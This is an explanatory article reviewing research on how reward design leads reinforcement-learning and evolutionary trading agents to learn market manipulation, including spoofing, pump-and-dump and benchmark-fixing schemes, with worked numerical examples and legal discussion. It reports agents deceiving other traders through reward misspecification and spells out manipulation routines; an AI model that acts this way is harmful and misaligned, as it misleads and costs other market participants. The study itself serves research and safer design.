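# Reward structures that lead reinforcement-learning traders to manipulate markets

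## How trading agents are rewarded and what counts as manipulation

Market manipulation is trading a security, or spreading information about it, to push its price away from the level ordinary supply and demand would set, or to mislead other traders about that supply and demand. Lawyers and economists have never agreed on a more precise definition. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018), in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, describe US federal courts as still split over whether trading alone, without a false statement, can ever be illegal manipulation. Even so, by their count, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US stock markets, brought 229 manipulation actions over five years, compared with 237 for insider trading.

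Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number from a reward function, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. A firm that trains a trader this way chooses what to reward, and the program works out how to score well. If manipulation earns the highest score in a particular market, a program that searches thoroughly enough can learn to manipulate even though nobody intended it. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, relate this to reward misspecification, the machine-learning term for an objective that leaves out part of what its designer wanted. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated markets and mathematical models, so the results depend as much on how the researcher built the market as on what the agent was rewarded for.

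### The order book and price impact

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, a list of unfilled offers ranked by price. A limit order states a quantity and the worst price its sender will accept, and it waits in the book until someone trades against it or the sender cancels it. A market order asks for an immediate trade at the best price available. Where several limit orders wait at the same price, the oldest trades first. Here is a small invented book, with prices in dollars:

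| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 100.80 | 500 |
| Sell | 100.60 | 300 |
| Sell | 100.50 | 200 |
| Buy | 100.00 | 200 |
| Buy | 99.90 | 300 |
| Buy | 99.70 | 400 |

The best bid is the highest price any buyer offers, here 100.00, and the best ask is the lowest price any seller will take, here 100.50. The spread is the gap between them, 0.50, and the mid-price is their midpoint, 100.25. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 paper, uses the same bid and ask in its example order book.

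Suppose a trader sends a market order to buy 400 shares. It takes all 200 shares at 100.50 and another 200 at 100.60. Trades happen at the prices of the waiting orders, as *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) points out, so the trader pays 100.55 on average. The best ask is now 100.60 and the mid-price 100.30. If the trader immediately sells the 400 shares, 200 go at 100.00 and 200 at 99.90, for an average of 99.95. This round trip, a sequence of trades that starts and ends with no holdings, loses 240 dollars. Moving a price is easy, but on its own it loses money.

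Price impact is the change in price that a trade causes. *An overall view of key problems in algorithmic trading and recent progress* (2020) separates temporary impact, which affects only the price of the trade itself, from permanent impact, which shifts the market price and so affects every later order. Tsaknaki and colleagues write the two as

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + f(v_t) + \text{noise}, \qquad \tilde{S}_t = S_{t-1} + \kappa v_t$$

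where $v_t$ is the number of shares the trader buys in step $t$ (negative for a sale), $S_t$ is the market price and $\tilde{S}_t$ is the price the trader actually gets. The function $f$ gives the permanent impact and the constant $\kappa$ the temporary impact.

*Price Impact* (2009) explains that even an uninformed purchase can shift a price permanently because trades are anonymous. Other traders cannot tell whether a purchase is informed, so they treat every purchase as possibly informed and revise their prices a little. *Limit Order Books* (2010) describes permanent impact as a change in how other traders behave after a trade. A manipulator can provoke that reaction without having any information.

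Waiting orders also influence other traders. When more volume waits on the bid side than on the ask side, the mid-price is more likely to rise next, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025). A common measure of this is the volume imbalance, which is the volume at the best bid minus the volume at the best ask, divided by their sum. In the book above it is zero. A new limit order to buy 600 shares at 100.00 would raise it to (800 − 200) / 1,000, or 0.6. The order costs its sender almost nothing unless somebody trades against it, and the sender can cancel it a moment later.

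### Spoofing, pump-and-dump and benchmark manipulation

Spoofing is the placing of orders meant to be cancelled, so that other traders misread supply or demand. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, programs a simulated spoofer with this routine:

1. Buy some shares, or start with shares already in hand.
2. Place limit orders to buy slightly below the best bid.
3. Wait while other traders, seeing apparent demand, raise their own bids.
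4. Move the false orders so that they stay near the best bid but never trade.
5. Sell the shares and cancel the false orders.

In the hypothetical order book, a spoofer might buy 200 shares at 100.50, place false buy orders that lead other traders to raise the best bid to 100.70, and then sell for a gain of 40 dollars before fees. The risk is that a large seller could fill the false orders before the spoofer cancels them, leaving it with unwanted shares. Honest traders also routinely buy, sell, and place and cancel orders, so the manipulation can be identified only from the sequence of actions.

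In a pump-and-dump, the trader buys enough to push the price up and then sells at the raised price. Outside the modelling literature the term often covers false rumours as well, but here it means moving the price by trading alone. The difficulty is that selling pushes the price back down, as the 240-dollar loss above shows. Fox and colleagues, who call the strategy "naked open market manipulation", conclude that it pays only when the sales lower the price less than the purchases raised it. They think such moments are fairly rare. As indirect evidence that some traders look for them, they cite work by the economist Adam Clark-Joseph on a futures contract tied to the S&P 500 share index. Eight high-frequency traders there regularly lost money on small orders and at times made a good deal more on large ones. Clark-Joseph argues that the small orders were probes. If a trader learned from them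 that there were few sellers near the best ask, and expected a wave of buyers shortly, it could buy aggressively, drive the price up, and sell to the incoming buyers without pushing the price back down.

Asymmetry can also come from the shape of the permanent impact function. If impact grows with the square root of order size, four purchases of 100 shares each raise the price by 4 × 10 = 40 units, while a single sale of 400 lowers it by only 20. The large sale gets a worse price for itself through temporary impact, so the profit is far from automatic. Tsaknaki and colleagues use the term dynamic arbitrage, which they take from the economists Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl, for a trading plan that satisfies

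$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[X_T] > 0, \qquad \text{where } X_T = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t \tilde{S}_t .$$

The trader ends with no position but still expects to have more cash than it started with, purely because of how its own orders moved the price.

Benchmark manipulation depends on a payoff outside the traded market. A benchmark estimates some market value, and contracts use it as a price or rate. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) gives the example of LIBOR, an estimate of the rate at which banks could borrow from each other, which supported more than 300 trillion dollars of loans. Banks with a stake in the result supplied the figures behind LIBOR, and courts convicted several parties of rigging it. Regulators and market participants then pressed for benchmarks computed from actual trades, which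 are harder, though not impossible, to distort. A common formula is the volume-weighted average price, the total money paid divided by the number of shares traded. The calculation that sets the benchmark is called the fixing and often covers a short window.

To manipulate a fixing, a trader holds a contract whose payout rises with the benchmark, buys during the window to raise the average, collects the payout, and then sells what it bought. Suppose other people have traded 600 shares in the window at an average of 100.25, and the trader then makes the 400-share purchase described earlier. The volume-weighted average rises from 100.25 to 100.37. If the trader's outside contracts pay the benchmark on 10,000 units, it gains 1,200 dollars. Even if it sells the 400 shares back on the same poor terms as before, it loses 240 dollars on the trades and makes a net profit of 960 dollars. The scheme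 breaks even with contracts on 2,000 units, so with contracts on only 1,000 units, the 120-dollar gain would not cover the trading loss.

This kind of manipulation is profitable whenever the outside gain exceeds the cost of trading, even without an asymmetric price response. Fox and colleagues think any sizeable outside interest would easily meet that test. They also report signs of the practice in stock markets. One study they cite found that the net asset values of actively managed US equity funds beat the S&P 500 by 0.5 to 2 percentage points on the last day of a quarter and lagged it on the following days. Another projected that one in a hundred closing prices involves manipulation, though Fox and colleagues call this extrapolation perhaps speculative.

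### How a reinforcement-learning trader learns

At each step the agent observes a state, which describes its situation. A trader's state might include whether it owns shares, whether it has unfilled orders, and how the current price compares with what it paid. The agent then chooses an action, such as buying, placing a limit order, cancelling, or doing nothing. The market moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Training looks for a policy with a high expected sum of rewards. Later rewards are usually discounted, so a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1.

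Q-learning, which Byrd describes as probably the most common method that needs no model of the environment, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every pair of state and action. The estimate stands for the immediate reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ plus the discounted rewards that follow. After each step the agent corrects it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

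Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The expression in square brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on $r$ and $s'$.

Suppose an agent places an order that costs 0.5 in fees and reaches a state whose best action it values at 2.0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target value for the order is −0.5 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.3. If the old estimate was 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.13, and more visits raise it further. The update can therefore raise the value of actions that lead to a later gain, even when those actions lose money at first. All three manipulations follow this pattern, starting with a cost or a risk and making a profit later. The update also uses only the amount of the reward, not its source, so a profit from misleading a buyer has the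 same effect on $Q$ as an equal profit from a good forecast.

### The reward as a sum of four terms

Most of the objectives that researchers give to trading agents fit one formula, with some of its parts switched off:

$$r_t = -v_t \tilde{S}_t \; + \; (q_t S_t - q_{t-1} S_{t-1}) \; + \; \psi \beta_t \; - \; c_t$$

The term $-v_t \tilde{S}_t$ is cash from trades after fees, negative for a purchase and positive for a sale. The bracket is the change in the value of the inventory, where $q_t$ is the number of shares held and $S_t$ is the market price. The agent's external holdings, $\psi$, are multiplied by the benchmark $\beta_t$, which is zero until it pays out at the fixing. The term $c_t$ is the sum of the penalties, such as those for carrying a large position or for behaviour that resembles spoofing.

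| Objective | Cash from trades | Inventory value | External holdings × benchmark | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-linked payoff | on | on, or replaced by a penalty on position size | off | sometimes on |
| Benchmark-linked payoff | on | sometimes on | on | off unless a designer adds one |
| Unconstrained profit objective | on | off | off | off |

A position-linked payoff can reward an agent for pushing the price before it has sold anything, if its position is large enough. Suppose a trader who already holds 10,000 shares makes the same 400-share purchase for 40,220 dollars. The value of its inventory at the mid-price rises by 40,620 dollars, from 1,002,500 to 1,043,120. The reward for the step is therefore +400, even though the trader paid more than the new mid-price for the shares it bought. If it had started with 1,000 shares, the reward would have been −50.

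These paper gains may not last through a whole episode. If the agent does not discount future rewards, the changes in inventory value cancel over the episode, leaving only the final value of the holdings minus their initial value. An agent that must finish with no shares therefore keeps only its cash, while one that may finish with shares, valued at the last market price, keeps the gain from pushing the price just before the end. Experiments with similar rewards can differ in whether the agent may finish with shares.

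Some position-linked objectives instead penalise the size of the holding. They are common for market makers, who post both bids and offers to earn the spread and do not want to hold many shares while the price moves. The weight on this penalty is called the inventory aversion parameter. The penalty gives the agent a reason to sell shares quickly, which it could conceivably do by misleading other traders about demand.

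When a manipulator's payoff is linked to a benchmark, Shearer and colleagues write its total payoff as its trading surplus plus $\psi\beta_T$, where $\psi$ is its holdings and $\beta_T$ is the final benchmark. The manipulator gains from a higher benchmark if $\psi$ is positive and from a lower one if $\psi$ is negative. Its total payoff can therefore rise even when its trading surplus falls.

The unconstrained profit objective has no term that rises directly with the market price. Byrd's learning agent receives its gain or loss when it closes a position, minus a small charge for every message it sends to the exchange. Tsaknaki and colleagues reward their agent with the cash flow from its trades and require it to end with no holdings. Neither agent gains from pushing the price until someone trades with it at the distorted price.

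Manipulation therefore requires a reward term that increases when the agent moves a price or misleads a trader, and a market in which it can do either. An agent trained on a recording of past prices can learn none of the strategies above, whatever its reward, because the recorded prices do not respond to its orders. Byrd simulates the entire market for this reason, so that other traders can react. Spoofing also cannot work if all the background traders, the simulated participants who make up the rest of such a market, ignore waiting orders. Moving a benchmark computed from very heavy trading may cost more than the agent's contracts are worth.

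Even where the reward and the market both allow manipulation, the agent still has to discover it. In Tsaknaki and colleagues' experiments, large random price swings kept every method they tried from finding the opportunity. The available actions also affect what a result means. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) was an early use of reinforcement learning to model spoofing, but Tsaknaki and colleagues observe that its model labelled certain actions as manipulative in advance, so the agent learned when to manipulate. It is harder for an agent to assemble a spoof from ordinary purchases, limit orders and cancellations, and more worrying for a firm that did not give it spoofing as an action.

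### Intent in the legal definition of spoofing

For US futures and swaps markets, the U.S. Code (2024) defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates those markets, interprets this definition in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013). Under its interpretation, recklessness is not enough for spoofing, and cancelling an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade is not a violation. A single instance can be a violation if the trader had the required intent. To judge intent, the commission considers the market context and the person's pattern of trading, including how often their orders fill.

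The rule for the closing period, when a market sets its settlement price, has a lower threshold than the spoofing rule because reckless disregard for orderly trading is enough to break it. The CFTC extends this idea to the windows in which price-reporting agencies collect trades for an index. A futures trader who recklessly disrupts a fixing could therefore break the law without the intent that spoofing requires. In stock markets, purpose matters again. Fox and colleagues would not consider a trader a manipulator if she unknowingly profited from an asymmetric price response, even if her trades looked identical to a manipulator's.

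It is hard to say how a requirement of intent applies to a table of Q-values. Byrd suggests that an agent that learns to spoof against its owner's wishes, or without its owner seeking it, may not be committing a violation under the current guidance. Byrd still calls the behaviour "inadvertent" spoofing and identifies it from the orders alone, using a trained classifier that scores how closely each run of twenty actions resembles those of the hand-coded spoofer. Tsaknaki and colleagues also leave intent out of their test, which is whether a round trip has positive expected cash flow.

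## Traders rewarded for portfolio growth: two early experiments

In two early experiments, researchers gave a simulated trader the goal of making its account grow. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues wrote up the first in 2015 and presented it at a conference in Brazil in May 2016. Mizuta (2020), of SPARX Asset Management, reported the second in *Does an Artificial Intelligence Perform Market Manipulation With Its Own Discretion?*. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues supplied their trader's manipulative actions, whereas Mizuta's trader built a manipulation from ordinary purchases and sales. Mizuta's trader used a genetic algorithm, not reinforcement learning.

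### A growth target in a rising market

The trader in Martínez-Miranda and colleagues' model manages a portfolio of two futures contracts, α and β, while prices are rising. Its capital $I_t$ is the market value of its contracts plus its cash, and its net profit over $T$ steps is

$$R = (I_T - I_0) - \sum_{t=0}^{T} \zeta_t$$

where $\zeta_t$ stands for transaction costs such as exchange fees. In the terms of the four-part reward formula, cash and inventory value both count, so this is a position-linked payoff.

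Buying contracts and holding them is almost free of risk in such a market, but it earns only the market's return. Suppose prices will rise 5% over the quarter and the trader's target is 8%. Holding won't be enough, so the trader has to buy and sell along the way. Every trade costs a fee and needs somebody on the other side. If nobody is selling β at an acceptable price, an honest limit order to buy it stays unfilled and the trader stays below its target. A spoofer can use false sell orders to bring the price of β down to an acceptable level. The growth target doesn't refer to manipulation, but because waiting isn't enough to meet it, it raises the value of anything that gets a trade done sooner.

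As a first comparison, the three researchers simulated a passive, an honest active and a spoofing trader over 92-day periods of rising prices, using the S&P 500 and the NASDAQ Composite in place of the two contracts. The passive trader made an average profit of 5.83%, the honest active trader 6.85% and the spoofer 7.68%. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations, which were between 4 and 6 percentage points. More seriously, the prices were historical closing prices, which could not react to the simulated spoofer's false orders. The extra profit must therefore have come from a benefit that the simulation assigned to spoofing, so the comparison is weak evidence that spoofing would have earned more in those markets.

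### Spoofing as a move on a grid

For the main analysis, Martínez-Miranda and colleagues replaced prices with a small grid of possible holdings:

| | One β | Two β | Three β |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two α** | $s_2$ | blocked | target |
| **One α** | $s_1$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ |

Each open cell is a state. The trader moves up by buying an α, right by buying a β, and down or left by selling. The target is the top right corner because, in a rising market, the largest holding grows most. The blocked cell represents poor liquidity. If the trader in $s_2$ tries to buy a β, it finds no seller and stays in $s_2$.

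A second grid has the same layout except that the blocked cell is in the bottom row. Spoofing switches the trader from one grid to the other. If the trader in $s_2$ spoofs to buy a β, the block moves to the bottom row and the trader enters the newly opened cell, one purchase from the target.

The trader can take nine actions: four honest trades, four manipulative versions of them, and doing nothing. Moving to a new cell earns a reward of -1, doing nothing earns 0, and reaching the target earns +1. The reward does not depend on rising prices, so only the target cell represents growth. The transition probabilities represent liquidity. In the basic version, the outcome of every action is certain, so a spoof always works.

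The researchers found the best policy by value iteration, which repeats the following calculation for every state until the values settle:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

They set $\gamma$ to 0.95. The trader uses value iteration, which takes the probabilities $P$ as given, so it never experiments. Q-learning would have to estimate the consequences of actions from experience. This trader starts out knowing how likely each outcome of a spoof is and works out when to use one.

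From $s_2$, spoofing reaches the target in two trades, while honest trading takes four: sell an α, buy a β, buy another β, and buy back the α. Since all trades cost the same, spoofing is the better choice. $s_2$ is the only state where spoofing beats honest trading. In most other states, the manipulative action is only as good as an honest one, because it costs the same and leads to the target just as quickly.

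Martínez-Miranda and colleagues then raised the cost of every manipulative action to 4.53, to represent a fine, and only honest actions remained optimal. The arithmetic behind that number shows what the fine has to offset. A single +1 at the target would not repay even two trades, so the results make sense only if the trader collects +1 on every step after it arrives. That stream is worth 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. With a fine of $F$, the two routes from $s_2$ are worth

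$$\text{honest: } -(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^3) + 0.95^4 \times 20 = 12.58$$

$$\text{spoofing: } -F - 0.95 + 0.95^2 \times 20 = 17.10 - F$$

The honest route becomes better than spoofing once the fine $F$ exceeds 4.52. The fine has to offset both the benefit of making two fewer trades and the value of reaching the target two steps sooner, so a more valuable target would need a larger fine.

Raising the fee on all trades would have the opposite effect, because the honest route uses twice as many trades as the spoofing route. By the same calculation, the honest route from $s_2$ is worth −2.26 at a fee of 5 per trade, which is less than doing nothing, while the spoofing route is still worth 8.30.

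The researchers also made spoofing unreliable, so that the block moved only half the time or one time in ten. Manipulative actions were still among the optimal ones in some states. A spoof that works one time in ten no longer beats the four-trade detour from $s_2$, but in other states the trader can add a pointless spoof to a trade that would have gone through anyway and lose nothing by it. The model also leaves out the risk that somebody fills the false order.

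The grid is also an odd model of a market. A trader with two α contracts cannot buy a second β, yet a trader with one α can. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these layouts because manipulation might not be optimal in others. Their result is best read as showing that a trader will manipulate wherever doing so shortens the path to the target, provided the trader already has a manipulation that works and costs no more than an honest trade.

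### Pinging and hidden orders

The same study models pinging, in which a fast trader places small limit orders between the best bid and the best ask and cancels them almost immediately. The trader does this to detect large orders that do not appear in the displayed book, such as those of institutional investors. The researchers described pinging as controversial but, unlike spoofing, not illegal.

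A spoofer acts on liquidity that the book displays, so in the model it observes its state fully. A pinging trader looks for hidden orders and has only a clue from the market's response. The same clue can arise in $s_2$, where there are hidden sellers of β and the manipulative purchase will be profitable, or in a matching state on the other grid, where there are no hidden sellers and the purchase may lose money.

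The researchers therefore used a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the trader assigns a probability $b(s)$, its belief, to each state. The trader scores each action by its average reward under that belief, $\sum_s b(s) R(s,a)$, plus the discounted value of the beliefs it may hold next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trade after a ping gains 2 if hidden sellers exist and loses 3 if they do not. A trader who puts the chance of hidden sellers at 70% expects to gain 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 and makes the trade. If it put the chance below 60%, it would expect a loss and should not trade.

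With equal costs, pinging was optimal after all five possible clues, and honest trading tied with it after only one. Pinging stopped being optimal when the researchers raised its cost to 4.91, which they describe as a higher transaction cost rather than a fine because pinging is legal. When they made its effect on liquidity uncertain, pinging again stopped being optimal in only some states.

### A genetic algorithm among trend followers

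Mizuta's trader could buy, sell or do nothing. It shared an artificial market with 900 other simulated traders, whose decisions combined a fundamental strategy (buying below an estimated true value and selling above it), a tendency to follow recent price movements, and random noise.

A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection by scoring many candidate solutions, keeping and recombining the better ones, making some random changes, and repeating. Each of Mizuta's candidates was a list of 800 actions. With 10,000 candidates and 1,500 generations, the search could test up to 15 million lists. There are $3^{800}$ possible lists, a number with 382 digits, so random guessing would have had almost no chance of finding a long coordinated pattern.

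The best strategy that emerged was a pump-and-dump. The trader's purchases raised the price, the trend followers bought too, and the trader then sold at the higher price. The trend followers' buying offset the price drop caused by the trader's own sales.

A simplified example shows how much trend following the scheme needs. Suppose buying one share raises the price from 100 to 101 dollars, and the trader pays 101. Trend followers then push the price up by 80% of its previous movement, first to 101.80 and then to 102.44. Selling the share lowers the price by 1 dollar, so the trader receives 101.44 and gains 44 cents. Without trend followers, the trader would have sold at 100 and lost a dollar. If trend followers added less than half of each previous movement, their purchases would raise the price by less than a dollar in total, and the trade would lose money however long the trader waited.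 Traders who focus on fundamental value make the scheme harder because they sell as the price rises.

Mizuta's experiment is stronger evidence of discovery than the 2015 grid model. In the grid model, a single action called "manipulative buy β" contains the false order, the cancellation and the purchase, so the trader only has to choose when to use it. None of Mizuta's three actions is manipulative by itself. A purchase becomes part of a pump-and-dump only through the sales that follow it, and the search had to find that connection. A firm that wanted to prevent manipulation could delete the four manipulative actions from the grid model and leave an honest trader. It could not do this with Mizuta's model, where the trader manipulates the market through ordinary buying and selling.

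Mizuta ran the whole model only once, so it is unclear how often another run would produce the same pattern. A fixed list of actions cannot adjust to what other traders do, so a list that succeeds in one simulated market may be partly fitted to chance events there. Mizuta also built in the opportunity for manipulation by including traders who would chase a rising price. The experiment could not have produced spoofing, because the trader could not place and cancel waiting orders.

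### Why recorded prices cannot teach manipulation

For comparison, Mizuta also ran a backtest, which scores a strategy on a given series of prices without letting its trades affect them. No list of actions can pump the price there. If $p_t$ is the recorded price at step $t$ and $v_t$ the number of shares bought, the profit from a round trip is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t\, p_t$$

and every $p_t$ is a constant. A purchase at step 1 has no effect on $p_{10}$, so the later sale brings in the same amount per share whatever the trader did before it. In the 100-dollar example, a flat recording would stay at 100 throughout and the round trip would earn nothing before fees. Training on such data can teach a program to buy before the recorded rises. In a market that responds, $p_{10}$ depends partly on $v_1$, and a learning method can then credit the early purchase with the better price at which the trader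 sells.

Researchers have long known about this limitation. In *Reinforcement Learning on a Futures Market Simulator*, Moriyama, Matsumoto and colleagues explained that most forecasting studies used past prices because they assumed that one trader's decisions do not move the market. The practice continues. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) describes a common simplification in which the agent pays a flat 0.1% per trade, whatever its size. Such a fee discourages frequent trading but leaves the recorded prices unchanged.

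Programs trained on recorded market data can exploit errors in the simulation. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) gives the example of a program that learns to trade at a price it could not have obtained in real time. This inflates its backtest results without misleading any trader. The program could still disturb prices once a firm deploys it, but its training would not have taught it to profit from doing so.

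*Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) offers simulators that include temporary and permanent price impact, to keep researchers from overestimating profits. Adding price impact can also let an agent learn to manipulate the market, because its purchases change the price at which it later sells. Spoofing also requires other traders who react to unfilled orders, like those in the simulated market of *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*.

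### Later searches for manipulative sequences

Later researchers replaced the fixed list of actions with traders that respond to the market. In *Decoding the Game* (2024), a thesis from the University of Technology Sydney, informed traders learn through Q-learning to send market orders that trigger further orders from uninformed traders. The manipulation consists of ordinary trades, as in Mizuta's experiment, but here reinforcement learning produces it. Tsaknaki and colleagues later obtained a pump-and-dump from the shape of price impact alone, with no trend followers in the model.

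Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) report the closest successor to Mizuta's experiment in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*. They placed one large institution among 20,000 small traders who tend to buy after prices have risen over five days. A small neural network sets how much the institution buys and sells each day, based on information such as the institution's holdings, the recent return and how far the price is from its fundamental value. An evolutionary method adjusts the network's 530 parameters to raise the portfolio's value at the end of 2,000 trading days.

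The trained institution repeated a cycle of about 222 days. It bought for about 26 days, pushed the price up for 38, sold gradually for 130, and then waited for the price to settle. Over 20 runs with different random events, it earned 37.7% on average and made a profit every time, while buying and holding lost 33.4%. Repeating the experiment addresses Mizuta's weakness of relying on a single run, though all 20 runs used the same market rules.

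Zhou and colleagues built part of the cycle into the market. They let the institution buy and sell at the same time, a practice known as wash trading, and programmed the market so that this raised the price. When they removed that effect without retraining the network, the cycles became less frequent but the average return rose slightly, from 36.7% to 39.7%, so wash trading was not the source of the profit.

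The researchers also examined whether the institution needed the small traders to follow it. In a simplified set of equations for the market, the price swings were almost as large without herding (2.17%) as with it (2.27%). The swings depended on price impact growing with the square root of order size, and disappeared when impact was made proportional to order size. This differs from the explanation of Mizuta's result, in which trend followers push the price up. However, the finding about herding comes from the equations, not from retraining the institution among traders who do not herd.

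Zhou and colleagues also compared training with a bonus for completing cycles to training on the final portfolio return alone. Without the bonus, the institution still completed 6 to 11 cycles and made a higher realised profit, 51% compared with 43%.

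## A market maker penalised for holding inventory

Objectives for simulated market makers often reward profit and penalise holding inventory. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas asked when spoofing is the best strategy under such an objective. Unlike the 2015 grid model, their model has no action labelled as manipulation.

Two later versions changed the definitions and the main theorem. *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) is a set of slides, and *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025) is an Oxford doctoral thesis.

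### The objective and the available orders

The market maker maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t \left( Y_t - \alpha\, q_{t+1}^2 \right)\right]$$

where $Y_t$ is the change in its wealth during step $t$, counting both cash and the inventory at the mid-price. The discount factor $\delta$ does the same job as $\gamma$ in Q-learning. The inventory after the step is $q_{t+1}$, negative if the market maker has sold shares it does not own, and $\alpha$ is the inventory aversion parameter. Because the penalty uses the square, holding four shares costs sixteen times as much as holding one. In the four-part reward formula, cash, inventory value and penalties are all switched on, so this is a position-linked payoff.

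The mid-price moves up or down by one tick, the smallest price change the exchange allows, with equal probability, so holding shares earns nothing on average. The market maker profits when one of its limit orders fills, because it then buys half a spread below the mid-price or sells half a spread above it. A market order costs it half a spread.

At each step it observes its inventory and the state of the order book, which Cartea and colleagues reduce to three regimes. The book is buy-heavy when the volume imbalance is above 1/3, which means that more than twice as many shares wait at the best bid as at the best ask. It is sell-heavy in the opposite case and otherwise neutral. The market maker can then do one of the following:

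- post a small limit order, for one unit, at the best bid or the best ask
- post a large limit order at either price
- buy or sell one unit with a market order
- do nothing

Limit orders that have not filled expire before the next step.

The fill probability is the chance that a limit order trades within one step. Write $p^b_\omega$ for a buy order and $p^a_\omega$ for a sell order when the book is in regime $\omega$, and $\vartheta$ for the spread. The expected reward from posting a buy order is then

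$$p^b_\omega \frac{\vartheta}{2} - \alpha \left[ p^b_\omega (q+1)^2 + (1-p^b_\omega)\, q^2 \right].$$

The formula is the same for small and large orders because the model lets at most one unit of a large order fill. Large orders differ in their effect on the next step. In the basic version, a large buy order always makes the book buy-heavy, and a large sell order always makes it sell-heavy. The order has expired by then, but Cartea and colleagues assume that the imbalance remains because other traders react with a delay and add their own orders on the same side.

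### A spoofing sequence in Cisco shares

The 2023 definition of spoofing is a large limit order on one side of the book, followed at the next step by a small or large limit order on the other side. To see why a market maker might choose this, take the fill probabilities that Cartea and colleagues estimated for Cisco at five-second steps:

| Order | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
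|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at the best ask | 6.7% | 10.1% | 17.7% |
| Buy at the best bid | 18.5% | 10.3% | 7.1% |

Suppose the market maker holds two shares and the book is sell-heavy. Holding fewer would reduce its penalty, but a sell order has only a 6.7% chance of filling, so it posts a large buy order instead. About 81% of the time nobody trades against that order, and the market maker still has two shares. The rest of the time it buys one and has three. Either way the book is now buy-heavy, so its next sell order has a 17.7% chance of filling, more than two and a half times the original chance.

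The following calculation, in cents, compares this sequence with two honest ones. It rounds Cisco's spread to one cent, applies no discount, and stops after two steps.

| Orders | Expected gain from the spread | Sum of expected squared inventories | Score at α = 0.01 | Score at α = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sell, then small sell | 0.079 | 7.34 | 0.005 | −0.361 |
| Small buy, then small sell | 0.138 | 9.55 | 0.042 | −0.435 |
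| Large buy, then small sell | 0.181 | 9.26 | 0.088 | −0.374 |

Spoofing scores best at the lower aversion, but at the higher one the market maker does better to keep trying to sell. The two strategies score equally when α is about 0.053 cents.

Much of the gain comes from the spread rather than from deception. Buy orders fill easily in a sell-heavy book, so even a small buy followed by a small sell earns more from the spread than two attempts to sell. Making the buy order large adds another 0.043 cents and lowers the expected inventory. In this model the false signal adds no extra risk, because a large order is no more likely than a small one to leave the market maker with an unwanted share.

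### Two reasons to post the large order

One familiar reason to spoof is to get rid of inventory. The market maker hopes that the large buy order will attract buyers without being filled.

The other reason to spoof is to complete a quick round trip. The market maker benefits if the large buy order fills, because it has bought at the bid and can sell at the ask in a book where sell orders fill quickly. Cartea and colleagues believe they are the first to study this purpose of spoofing.

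Whether the market maker prefers the large order to fill depends on its expected future reward with and without a fill. In the Cisco example, a fill earns half a cent immediately. It also raises the squared inventory from 4 to 9, which adds 5α to the penalty at once and more for as long as the extra share remains. When α is small, the half cent outweighs the added penalty, so the market maker prefers a fill. When α is larger, it prefers no fill. At five-second steps, both preferences occur within the range of α where spoofing is optimal for Cisco. For Amazon, spoofing is optimal only where the market maker prefers a fill.

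The later versions changed the terminology because of this result. Cartea and colleagues now call the whole pattern "quote-based manipulation" and reserve "spoofing" for cases where the market maker prefers the large order not to fill. García Arenas also narrows the pattern, counting a large buy order only if the market maker already holds shares and a large sell order only if it is short, so that a fill would always move it further from its goal of zero inventory. The rest of this section uses "spoofing" in the broader 2023 sense unless otherwise noted.

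The distinction matters under the US definition of spoofing in futures and swaps markets, which requires an intent to cancel before execution. A trader who hopes for a fill has no such intent. García Arenas adds that the definition may not cover orders that expire. He argues that European market-abuse law and US securities law depend instead on whether the order is misleading, so they could cover both motives.

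### Conditions on fill probabilities

Cartea and colleagues prove that spoofing is optimal for some values of α if the fill probabilities meet these conditions:

$$p^a_{SH} < p^a_N < p^a_{BH}, \qquad p^b_{SH} > p^b_N > p^b_{BH}, \qquad p^b_{BH} < p^a_{BH}, \qquad p^a_{SH} < p^b_{SH}$$

The subscripts stand for sell-heavy, neutral and buy-heavy. Sell orders fill more easily the more the book leans towards buyers, and buy orders fill more easily the more it leans towards sellers. A sell order is also more likely to fill than a buy order in a buy-heavy book, and less likely in a sell-heavy one.

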